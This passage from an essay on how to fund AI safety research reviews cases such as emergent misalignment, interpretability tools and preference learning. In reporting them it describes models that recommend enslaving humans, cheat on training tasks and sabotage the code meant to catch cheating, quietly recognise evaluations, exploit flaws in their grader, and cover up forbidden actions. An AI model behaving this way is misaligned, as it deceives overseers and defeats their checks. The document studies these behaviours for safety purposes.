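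Some of the models trained on insecure code gave strange answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The team investigated and published the results as *Emergent Misalignment* in February 2025. They had trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies code with security flaws and doesn't warn the user. On a selection of open-ended questions, about 20% of the trained model's answers were misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave humans. None of the original model's answers were misaligned.

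Before publishing, the team gave other researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. Polanyi measured originality in much the same way. Other groups soon reproduced the effect, whereas nobody reproduced Lord Rayleigh's result on hydrogen atoms.

A control experiment suggested a possible use. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same code did not make the model misaligned. The model's wider behaviour apparently depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

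In November 2025 Anthropic reported a more practical version of the problem. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also began to misbehave in other ways, and sometimes sabotaged code meant to detect cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, it still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Anthropic said it had started using this method to train Claude. Research on emergent misalignment therefore had a payoff, as defined here, within about nine months, although the evidence that the method helps comes from Anthropic itself.

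Other researchers have studied how to detect or reverse the effect. In 2025, a team at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to find features associated with it, and showed that training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely undo it.

No funder could have chosen to support research on emergent misalignment in 2024, because nobody knew the phenomenon existed. The study that led to its discovery was about models describing themselves. That study had a theory of impact, and it had fast feedback because training a model on a few thousand examples takes hours. The striking phenomenon came later, and the useful result had little to do with the study's original topic. The researchers' freedom to follow a surprise mattered, as it had with Ishino's odd repeats. But Ishino's group had no idea what the repeats were for, whereas anyone who worked on AI safety could see why it was bad for a model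 to recommend enslaving people.

### The plan to explain everything

According to Lindsey, the main agenda of Anthropic's interpretability team was long more ambitious. The team wanted to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these work together to produce behaviour. This plan had a theory of impact, since a complete explanation would let people check a model for deception. The work also revealed many striking phenomena.

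Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Haiku 3.5 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The model's activations contained the word "rabbit" before it began the second line, so it was planning its rhyme ahead. The researchers found this with an *attribution graph*, which estimates how strongly each feature inside a model affects a particular answer. But each graph covers only one answer to one prompt, and it leaves out some of the computation.

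Researchers pursuing the plan could measure how well they had rebuilt a model's activations, but the sparse autoencoder episode showed that a better score did not always bring a more useful explanation. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Nanda said that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. Nanda had previously given the field a low chance of being an "incredibly big deal", but now gave it a high chance of being a "medium big deal", as one of several imperfect safeguards. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* followed in December.

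A year later, on December 3, 2026, Lindsey reported that Anthropic's priorities had also shifted substantially. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to reach, but Lindsey gives other reasons too:

- Developers can catch many problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.
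- AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which interpretability can help to answer.

The team now focuses on monitoring models for misbehaviour they don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic research on how models think and how they generalise from training.

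This is weaker evidence against the old plan than it may seem, because a team could reasonably leave a promising ten-year project if people urgently needed its help with something else. Lindsey's reasons are partly that the plan turned out to be hard and partly that interpretability has become useful, and the two are not easy to separate.

### Turning activations into text

The shift was easier because the team had a new tool, the natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that the company had learned a lot from sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, but that their outputs were still complicated and had to be interpreted.

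It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. The first takes in a list of activations, h, and writes a short description of it, z.
2. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Its attempt is ĥ(z).
3. Training changes both models to make the error ‖h − ĥ(z)‖² as small as possible.

A person can read this description directly, unlike a sparse autoencoder's list of features, but the formula again does not reward it for being true or even readable. In some early experiments, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the rebuilding error fell. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training the two models on ordinary summaries of text, then penalizing them for drifting too far from how they wrote after that training.

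The models could still have developed a private code that looks like English. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The second model rebuilt the activations almost as well from the altered descriptions, so it was apparently relying on the ordinary meaning of the words.

The DeepMind team had learned to distrust scores like this one, which measures how well activations are rebuilt. Kantamneni, one of the lead researchers on this project, had also co-led the study in which sparse autoencoder probes gave no consistent advantage. This time the researchers also checked whether the descriptions contained facts that the activations ought to hold, such as a user's likely occupation. In all three Claude models they tested, the descriptions became more informative as the score improved. Some gains were small, and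 on one of the five checks, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%.

### What the descriptions revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. But the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". It seemed to persistently treat the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply that someone had forgotten to translate. They searched the training data and found such examples.

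In another case, the researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the disagreement. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer before using the calculator, and that its activations reflected the discrepancy only as it gave its answer. An attribution graph supported the first part of this explanation. Here the older tools helped check an explanation that the newer one had suggested.

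The researchers also looked for cases where the model recognised a test without saying so. They sampled 50 points in each of its responses and checked whether any of the descriptions mentioned being tested. They found such a sign in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own words. For comparison, they found a sign in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and in both the user was designing evaluations.

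Nobody can directly check what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their measure changed when it should. It rose when they steered the model towards the idea of a test and fell when they steered away from it. It also stayed the same or fell when they made the test prompts more realistic. The measure is only good for comparisons. A result of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% chance to being tested, and on one evaluation, where the model could blackmail an engineer, the measure showed less suspicion than the model openly expressed.

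The descriptions also contain many false details. One wrongly described a passage about Korean history as mentioning a particular set of royal records. Broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several points in the text. The researchers could measure this only for claims about the text the model was reading, because they had no comparable way to check claims about its thoughts.

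A more controlled test used a model that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. AI agents tried to work out why the model behaved oddly. Agents with natural language autoencoders could find the cause without seeing the model's training data, while those with sparse autoencoders could not do so reliably. But natural language autoencoders did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents discovered.

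Lindsey says that Anthropic now uses tools of this kind as the basis for monitors it runs in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. This is a clear practical benefit, and the plan to explain everything helped lead to it, because researchers got the idea of compressing activations and rebuilding them from that plan. But the new tool succeeded partly because researchers gave up on a complete explanation. It describes some of what a model is representing, but not how the model computes it.

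### The defence of the ambitious plan

In December 2025, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied to the turn towards pragmatism with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao mainly argues that understanding a model matters most when two explanations fit its outward behaviour equally well. For example, an honest model and one waiting for a chance to deceive people may answer every test question the same way. Gao compares looking inside a model to using a debugger, which shows a programmer what each part of a program is doing, instead of guessing from the messages the program prints.

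Gao also thinks the plan has better feedback than its critics suggest. Gao's team trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so that each part was connected to only a few others. To explain how such a model does a simple task, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark, the researchers delete every part the task does not seem to need. If the model can still do the task, the remaining parts are enough to explain it. These explanations were about 16 times smaller than those for ordinary models with similar performance. Researchers can therefore track whether explanations are getting smaller while remaining accurate. But these models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train as ordinary ones, and closing a quotation is much simpler than deceiving someone.

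In an earlier proposal for historical research, Gao asked how large shifts in a science depend on small improvements. One possible answer was that most shifts begin as attempts at small improvements that accidentally uncover something deeper, and that it is hard to tell beforehand which attempts will do so. Another was that everyone can see from the start which work is a long shot with a large potential reward. Emergent misalignment looks more like the first case and the ambitious plan more like the second, so one answer may not cover the whole field.

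In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, went further and argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had overestimated how hard the problem is. Cammarata thinks researchers were mostly wrong to blame superposition when a neuron seemed to have several unrelated meanings. During training, a neuron adds meanings related to those it already has. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it mixed unrelated things.

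Much of the argument concerns InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that researchers had long used as their main example. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its design but the same number of neurons and the same data, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also studied the large language model Qwen3-32B, looking separately at what makes each neuron's activity positive and what makes it negative. About 90% of these cases had one main meaning, about 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it studied, even by its most generous measure.

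If this is right, many people gave up on the ambitious plan partly because of a false belief about neural networks. But Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on where one sets the threshold for a single meaning. Knowing what every neuron responds to would also leave a lot to explain, just as a reader can know every word in a legal contract without knowing what it commits them to. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in the work during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire. His interest shows the idea has attracted attention, but it also gives Goodfire a financial reason to promote the idea.

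The dispute matters to anyone who funds research into fascinating phenomena, because a phenomenon can attract researchers for years before anyone finds out that they have misunderstood it. In 2023, Ngo listed superposition among the field's more fundamental findings. The original example came from Cammarata and Chris Olah, who found in 2019 that a car detector seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it.

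### The four cases compared

| Case | Aim at the start | Phenomenon | Theory of impact | Fast feedback | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences, 2017 | Teach machines goals that are hard to write down | No | Yes | Yes | Training chatbots |
| Steering, 2023 | Learn how goals form in a network | Yes | Vague | Yes | Auditing Claude models |
| Emergent misalignment, 2025 | See whether models can describe their own habits | Only after the study began | Yes, but for a different result | Yes | Training Claude |
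| Complete explanation | Explain all of a network's mechanisms | Yes | Yes, an end-state plan | Partly | Tools for audits and monitoring |

Fast feedback looks like the best signal in this table, because it was clearly present in all three projects that led to a use and only partly present in the plan that remains unfinished. But it may simply be common. Neural networks are easy to experiment on, so suppose that 80% of all safety projects have fast feedback, whether or not anyone ever uses their results. The chance that three projects picked at random would all have it is

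0.8³ ≈ 0.51

A funder would expect to see the same pattern about half the time even if feedback made no difference.

In the table, having a theory of impact is a weaker signal than its supporters might hope. Christiano and colleagues had a good one from the start, but they were also improving a known method. In the other two successful cases, the researchers couldn't explain why their result might matter before they had it, but they could soon afterward. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that asking for a theory of impact a few months into a project would have been little burden, while requiring an accurate one beforehand might have excluded both.

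The entries also depend on the starting point chosen for each project. Steering began with a phenomenon and a vague theory of impact if it started with Turner's maze, but with a clear safety aim if it started with representation engineering. Someone who dates emergent misalignment from the first strange answers would say that the phenomenon was there from the beginning. Once the outcome is known, people can easily choose a starting point that favours the signal they prefer. A fair test would need people to record the signals before anyone knew what the projects would produce.

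All of these cases are also in the table because they are well known. The table is a small tracing study with the same weakness as Project Hindsight and TRACES, because it leaves out similar projects that came to nothing. Its oldest project is from 2017, so it also can't include any safety research that takes twenty years to become useful. It would therefore make short horizons look sensible even if the most valuable work were slow.

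Examples of research that showed promising signals but failed are easy to find. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda discusses a well-known project from David Bau's research group that edited a language model's knowledge so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Asked how to get there, the model gave directions to Rome. The result was striking, the experiments were quick, and the work had an obvious possible use in removing dangerous knowledge from models. But the edit seems to have added a very strong new association without deleting the old one. When a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model could answer Rome. Nanda thinks methods for making models forget dangerous knowledge have a similar problem, because they mostly suppress the knowledge, and a person with full control of the model can often bring it back. Nanda still considers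 the original project good research that helped develop better experimental methods, so it may still prove useful indirectly.

### A count that includes the failures

Few people have counted failed safety projects. One who has is Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster who in 2021 reviewed grants that the Long-Term Future Fund had made in 2018 and 2019. The fund supports work aimed at improving the long-term future, and much of its money goes to AI safety. Sempere spent between a few minutes and an hour on each grant. He looked for public information about what the grantee had done and compared it with what the fund had expected.

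| Outcome | Grants |
|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 |
| As successful as expected | 5 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 |
| Not successful | 3 |
| Too little information | 6 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If every grant with too little information to judge had been a success, the figure would be 74%. Some of the uncertainty is probably because a person who spends a grant learning a subject may leave little for an outsider to find.

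These rates are much higher than the 5% of medical promises that led to a licensed treatment, but the two are hardly comparable. A grant could succeed in Sempere's review by producing a good series of essays or helping someone into a new career, neither of which shows that research was later used. The review also relied on one person's judgement, and a grant could exceed expectations because the fund had expected little.

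The review does not record which grants had a phenomenon, a theory of impact or fast feedback, so we can't tell from it whether any of these signals helped. Even if it did, 23 grants would be too few. Suppose 12 of them had some signal and seven of those succeeded, compared with four of the 11 without it. The success rates would be 58% and 36%, but even if the signal were worthless, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time.

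A review two or three years after a grant can also miss the recipient's later work. In April 2019 the fund gave $30,000 to Alex Turner, then a doctoral student, for theoretical work on how to build AI systems that pursue goals in moderation and accept correction. Turner's team found the cheese direction in 2023, in a project on a different subject. Sempere could not have counted that finding in 2021, and it is hard to say how much the 2019 grant contributed to it.

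## Whether a deadline and harmful uses change the answer

Two or three years may be too soon to judge a grant, but a safety funder can't wait indefinitely. If the systems it worries about arrive in ten years, even good research that takes twenty will come too late.

### How long discoveries take to become useful

Most measurements of the delay come from medicine. In 2008 Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ioannidis and two colleagues took treatments that had worked in highly cited clinical trials and measured how long ago researchers had made the discovery behind each one. *Turning Science into Therapies* (2009), a blog post about the study, gives an average of about 24 years and a range of 14 to 44. These figures exclude treatments that failed, and Hooker (2008) suggested on a mailing list that someone extend the study to include them.

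*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* followed 101 medical promises for about 20 years after publication. With a delay this long, a few more may have led to treatments later, but probably not many, because ideas rarely reached their first human study after 10 to 12 years.

Medical researchers often quote a different delay, 17 years. Three studies arrived at it, but they measured different, overlapping parts of the process. One of them, the newborn-care study by Grant and colleagues, traced citations back through four generations of papers, and including a fifth would have made the delay longer. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question*, reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found that few were comparable. They concluded that existing knowledge of the delays was of limited use to anyone managing research.

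Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017), in *The Dual Frontier*, measured distance in citations instead of years. They looked for citation chains connecting 32 million research articles to 4.8 million US patents. Of the articles that anyone had cited, about 80% were connected to a later patent, typically in two to four steps. This is weaker support for open-ended research than the 80% figure suggests, because citations branch so quickly that a chain can easily exist even when the inventor never needed the original article. If 20 later articles cite each article, three steps reach 8,000 articles. Even if patents cite only one article in 1,000, about eight of those 8,000 would be cited in a patent.

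### Why safety research may move faster than medicine

A safety technique can go into use as soon as one AI company decides to run it, while a new drug has to go through animal tests, several stages of human trials and a regulator's review. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) draws a similar contrast between mathematics, where a computer can check a candidate solution at almost no cost, and biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

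The record of safety research is consistent with this, since preference learning, steering and emergent misalignment all led to a use within about five years. But that record is too short to include a delay of 24 years.

Medicine can also speed up in an emergency. Brunel University's *Time lags in the translation of medical research* lists a 2020 paper by Hanney and colleagues on why a COVID-19 vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years. Regulators authorised the first messenger RNA vaccine even sooner, in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. But in 2005 researchers had already published a key step in making messenger RNA usable as a drug, and others had worked for decades on the fatty particles that carry it into cells. The emergency greatly shortened the last stage but could not have replaced the earlier research. A funder who expects a similar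 emergency in AI has a reason to pay for open-ended work now, provided the emergency is far enough away for that work to become useful first.

### How AI is changing the pace

AI systems are starting to do research themselves, which could make past delays a poor guide to future ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this length has been doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly software. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

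ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for more uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Real research is also messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths projected from METR's results with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If task lengths double every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is a lag of about 18 months. A constant lag would be a modest correction, but Naam says the gap is growing.

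Open-ended research also depends on judgement about what to study, which is harder to train because nobody can score it quickly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Scientists already ask models for help with choosing what to study. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked the model to propose what to investigate when they were exploring research directions, but usually supplied the idea themselves when they were working on a specific question.

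### Whether faster research beats the deadline

On an optimistic reading of these trends, AI will shorten the time between a strange finding and its use. A researcher who discovers an unexplained direction in a model's activations could have AI agents test a hundred explanations in a week. Work that would have taken twenty years might then take five, and open-ended research could still prove useful before the deadline.

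The pessimistic reading is that AI produces ideas faster than anyone can test them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. Checking uses up some of the saved time too. Among the scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking what the AI had produced. (The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may include too many keen users.)

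Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that scientists are unlikely to pay for testing an AI-generated hypothesis without a good reason to expect a result. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating such ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. If new ideas are left waiting to be tested, paying for more of them achieves little. Codreanu and colleagues also found that scientists reported a shift toward safer questions, so AI could be making research both faster and less adventurous.

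Safety research falls between these readings. Most interpretability experiments need no laboratory, so AI agents can run them without waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover. But a fast experiment on a current model can't show that a lie detector will work on a future one.

The deadline may also move. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's main estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

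Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that this doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any large speedup, although a shortage could still slow progress later. For now, it seems unwise to assume that the deadline will stay the same while research accelerates.

Suppose dangerous systems are ten years away at the pace of research before AI sped it up. A safety project needs six years of research, and companies then need two years to adopt the result. AI speeds up capabilities research and safety research equally, but doesn't speed up adoption.

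| Speedup | Dangerous systems arrive after | Safety result is in use after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 6 + 2 = 8 years | Two years early |
| 2 times | 5 years | 3 + 2 = 5 years | Just in time |
| 4 times | 2.5 years | 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 years | One year late |

Faster research can therefore make a project miss its deadline. It helps only if AI speeds up safety work more than capabilities work, or if somebody shortens the adoption stage. Anthropic's interpretability team, which has a horizon of 6 to 18 months, has an advantage because it works inside the company that would adopt its results. An outside researcher could gain some of that advantage by involving an AI developer early.

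### If nobody can foresee uses, nobody can foresee harms

The case for open-ended research says that nobody can predict what a discovery will be used for. The same reasoning applies to harmful uses.

A clear practical aim doesn't prevent unforeseen harm either. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as safe refrigerants to replace gases that could poison people or catch fire, and CFCs served that purpose very well. In 1973 James Lovelock, who had found traces of CFCs in the air far out over the Atlantic, wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, who had followed up his measurement because they were curious about what eventually happened to these traces, showed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer.

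Wei Dai, a computer scientist who worked on an early forerunner of cryptocurrency, raised the problem in a comment on the DeepMind team's post. Dai agreed with Ngo that curiosity often drives important discoveries, but pointed out that it had also driven most progress in AI, at least until commercial incentives took over in recent years. Dai hesitated to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity, and wondered whether some of Dai's own interests, including early cryptocurrency, had done more harm than good.

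Dai was particularly worried about "illegible" safety problems, which company leaders and policymakers don't recognise. Leaders might refuse to release a model that openly insults its users, but release one that has subtly bad judgement. A successful safety project can therefore make things worse if it fixes only the obvious problem, because the company then releases the model sooner with the hidden problem unfixed.

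Ngo answered that the danger came from people who had set aside trying to understand cognition and instead chased measurable results with ever larger networks. He suggested that, if this is right, there should be many researchers who avoided deep learning because it didn't explain how thinking works.

Ngo had not looked up the answer, and the history is mixed. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn did attack neural networks on these grounds. They argued that networks couldn't explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. But networks were also unpopular because they needed a lot of data and computing, and other methods often worked just as well. Curiosity about the mind also played a large part in creating neural networks. David Rumelhart, who helped popularise the standard training method in 1986, was a psychologist,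 and his co-author Geoffrey Hinton wanted to know how the brain learns. Others later scaled up what they had built. So Ngo may be right about the scaling, but Dai is right that much of the earlier work came from curiosity.

Dai replied that people need to reason carefully about consequences, because the world is too complicated and changes too quickly for anyone to choose good strategies by following intuition or virtue. Ngo asked for examples of good outcomes from such reasoning. Dai offered some, but admitted that good examples were hard to find because humans are very bad at this kind of reasoning. Ngo found economics the most convincing example, but wasn't sure whether game theory had made nuclear war more or less likely. Ngo argued that if people are so bad at reasoning about consequences, they should prefer strategies that don't rely on it. Dai thought such strategies had worked better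 in the past, when slower change gave people more chances to learn from their mistakes.

If Ngo is right that nobody can predict what an important discovery will lead to, nobody can promise that a deeper understanding of intelligence will mostly help safety. Dai's remedy, to think harder about consequences, also requires predictions, so it will work best where people can foresee at least the main effects. The best-known example of a capability side effect in safety research seems to be such a case.

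### Preference learning and the chatbot boom

Critics of preference learning say that it made chatbots commercially viable. Before it, language models mostly continued whatever text they received, and might respond to a question with more questions. Preference learning helped turn them into assistants that answered questions, and ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users within about two months of its release. Rival companies hurried to catch up, and investors put billions into larger models. Preference learning was meant to make AI safer, but it may therefore have brought dangerous AI closer.

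Paul Christiano helped invent the method, which is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and defended it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that it wasn't yet very important commercially, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. As models improved, he argued, the method would become more valuable, but companies would also become more certain to invent it themselves. Holding it back could even be risky, because people would underestimate what models could do and then face a more sudden jump when they found out.

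OpenAI's experiments from 2022 partly support this. Users preferred models trained only to imitate human-written answers over the original GPT-3, and training on human comparisons improved those models further. A decent chatbot would probably have appeared without preference learning, though perhaps later, and nobody knows how much later. ChatGPT's free, simple website also contributed to its success.

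This side effect was easier to foresee than the damage from CFCs. The stated aim in 2017 was to make AI systems do what people want, and customers pay for that. A funder who had asked how the method would reduce risk could have used the answer to ask who else would find it useful.

### Whether understanding models helps people build better ones

The evidence of side effects is weaker for interpretability, but Potts's example of induction heads shows how they can happen. Once researchers knew about induction heads, they could test whether a new design could do the same job, which gave capability research a proxy task. Early state space models did badly on such tests, and their designers used the results to improve the models.

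Segerie was probably right to stop worrying about a large effect, because people who build models already have excellent feedback. They can try a change, measure the score and keep the change if it helps, without knowing why it works, so a partial explanation of the model often adds little.

A much better explanation of models, however, might do more to help people build stronger ones. That could be among the unlisted uses that Ngo hopes will come from principled understanding. For instance, finding the training examples that led Claude Opus 4.6 to reply in the wrong language helps make a better product, whether or not it makes a safer one. The ambitious plan to explain everything could therefore have both the largest safety benefits and the largest side effects.

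### How to tell which side benefits more

One useful way to measure how much a safety result speeds up AI development is to estimate how much ordinary progress it replaces. Suppose an interpretability finding lets developers reach the same performance with 10% less computing, in a field where better methods already cut the computing needed by two-thirds every year. The finding replaces about five weeks of ordinary progress. If other developers would soon have found it anyway, it speeds up progress by less. A funder can compare that speedup with what the finding does for safety, such as catching hidden goals that other methods miss.

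Counting who uses a result also helps, but raw counts can mislead. If 100 later projects use a result, 80 for capabilities and 20 for safety, it may look better suited to capabilities. But if 95% of AI researchers work on capabilities and 5% on safety, a safety researcher is nearly five times as likely as a capabilities researcher to use it. That suggests the result is especially suited to safety, but it doesn't cancel the effect of the 80 capabilities projects.

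AI agents make a more direct test practical. Researchers could give natural language autoencoders to agents investigating a model's odd behaviour, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, and to agents trying to raise a model's scores on difficult tasks. They could then compare both groups with agents that lacked the tool. If the tool helped a lot with the investigations and hardly at all with raising scores, that would be good evidence that it favours safety.

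To check for the problem that Dai describes, a funder would need to know how companies decide when to release a model. If a company held back a model because of a visible fault and released it once a safety technique had fixed the fault, the technique probably brought the release forward. The funder would then also need to know whether independent testers had looked for faults that nobody had complained about.

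Most of these tests require a result, so a funder can't use them to decide whether to start an open-ended project. Researchers can still run some of them before publishing, and show a worrying finding only to safety teams at first. But keeping a finding secret stops strangers from following it up, as Mojica followed up the Osaka group's paper.

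## How to decide when no use can be named

A funder deciding whether to start an open-ended project can look at what the idea has explained so far, what the researchers want to do next and how much that would cost, even though there is no result to test or use to evaluate. Philosophers of science have written about these decisions since the 1970s, and economists have worked out when it makes sense to try a risky project before a safer one.

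### Worth pursuing without being worth believing

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. Scientists who accept a theory treat it as if it were true, but they can pursue a theory, meaning work on it, while thinking it is probably false. Every new theory starts with less evidence than its established rivals, so if scientists worked only on the best-supported theory, they would never gather the evidence a new one needs.

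*Scientific Promise* (Fischer, 2026) gives the example of Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who proposed in the 1980s that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Most research at the time blamed acid, so other doctors had good reason not to accept the theory. But it was well worth pursuing, because doctors could kill the bacteria with antibiotics and see whether the ulcers came back, which they mostly didn't. Research can also succeed and leave little more to pursue, as when David Hilbert solved the main problem in the theory of invariants, a branch of algebra, around 1890.

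Even if a reviewer thinks a proposal's central idea is probably wrong, the funder still needs to know whether anyone would learn much by trying it before rejecting the proposal.

Duerr and Fischer (2025) argue in *Rationally warranted promise* that some reasons to pursue an idea play no clear part in deciding whether to accept it, so the standard for pursuit is not just a lower standard for acceptance. Ernest Rutherford's analogy between the atom and the solar system, for example, was poor evidence about atoms, but it suggested what physicists should work out next. The philosopher Laurie Anne Whitt thought an analogy was most useful when scientists understand the familiar thing well, can match its parts precisely to the unfamiliar one, and have not yet fully explored the likeness. Interpretability researchers often compare a neural network to a computer program to be reverse-engineered. Programmers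 understand programs very well, but researchers still disagree about which parts of a network correspond to a program's variables. By Whitt's conditions, the analogy leaves plenty to explore but is not very precise.

### What an idea's record can show

Imre Lakatos, another philosopher of science, judged whole research programmes, which are series of theories that share the same core assumptions. He called a programme progressive if it made surprising new predictions and some of them came true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return around the end of 1758, and it did, after both men had died. A degenerating programme only adjusts its theories to fit known facts.

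Lakatos thought research foundations could reasonably refuse money to a degenerating programme. But he thought such a programme might recover, so a scientist could rationally stay with it. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, this standard could never require a scientist to give up a programme, because waiting a little longer would always be allowed.

Laudan preferred to look at how quickly a programme was solving new problems. In the early 1800s, John Dalton's atomic theory had much less support than the older theory that chemical elements combine more readily with some elements than with others. But Dalton's theory predicted that elements combine in fixed ratios, which quickly gave chemists a lot to measure. By Laudan's rule, it was rational for chemists to work on the atomic theory even before they had good reason to believe it.

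Fischer points out that the rule can't explain why the first few scientists should join, because a new idea has no record. How good a record looks also depends on the period a judge chooses. Particle physics looks slow since the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 but very successful over the past century. The number of researchers matters too, because more people usually solve more problems. If 30 researchers solve six problems a year with one approach and two researchers solve one with another, the popular approach progresses six times as fast, but each researcher on the small team solves two and a half times as many problems. A funder choosing where to add a researcher should care more about output per researcher, although the small team may have found the easiest problems first.

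### Whether anyone can judge in advance

The philosopher Jamie Shaw, who has written several papers on awarding research grants by lottery, raises a deeper objection, taken from Feyerabend. Judges have to use standards based on current knowledge, but a successful project might overturn that knowledge. Galileo's work conflicted with much of what experts of his time believed, so their standards would have counted against it. If this is right, people can tell only afterwards which research was worth pursuing.

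*What Should We Do in Science?*, a University of Turku blog post, replies that the objection assumes science will change radically, which nobody can know either. It also argues that a funder can judge whether an experiment will produce a result without predicting what that result will be. Nobody knows whether fusion power will ever be commercially useful, but physicists can estimate whether a planned reactor would help answer that question.

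This reply works well once somebody has an experiment in mind. *Sins of inquiry* (DiMarco and Khalifa, 2022) offers a related way to criticise research, based on norms for asking and answering questions. For instance, a reviewer can object that a planned experiment would give the same result whether or not the idea behind it is true, which is a fault in the plan however science develops later.

### Four questions for a proposal

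A funder can turn these arguments into questions that an applicant can answer without naming a use. The table shows how far people who hold each of the three positions on early-stage research would accept the questions.

| Question | Look for a fascinating phenomenon | Demand a theory of impact | Look for fast feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the idea predicted something surprising? | Yes | Only if the prediction bears on risk | Yes |
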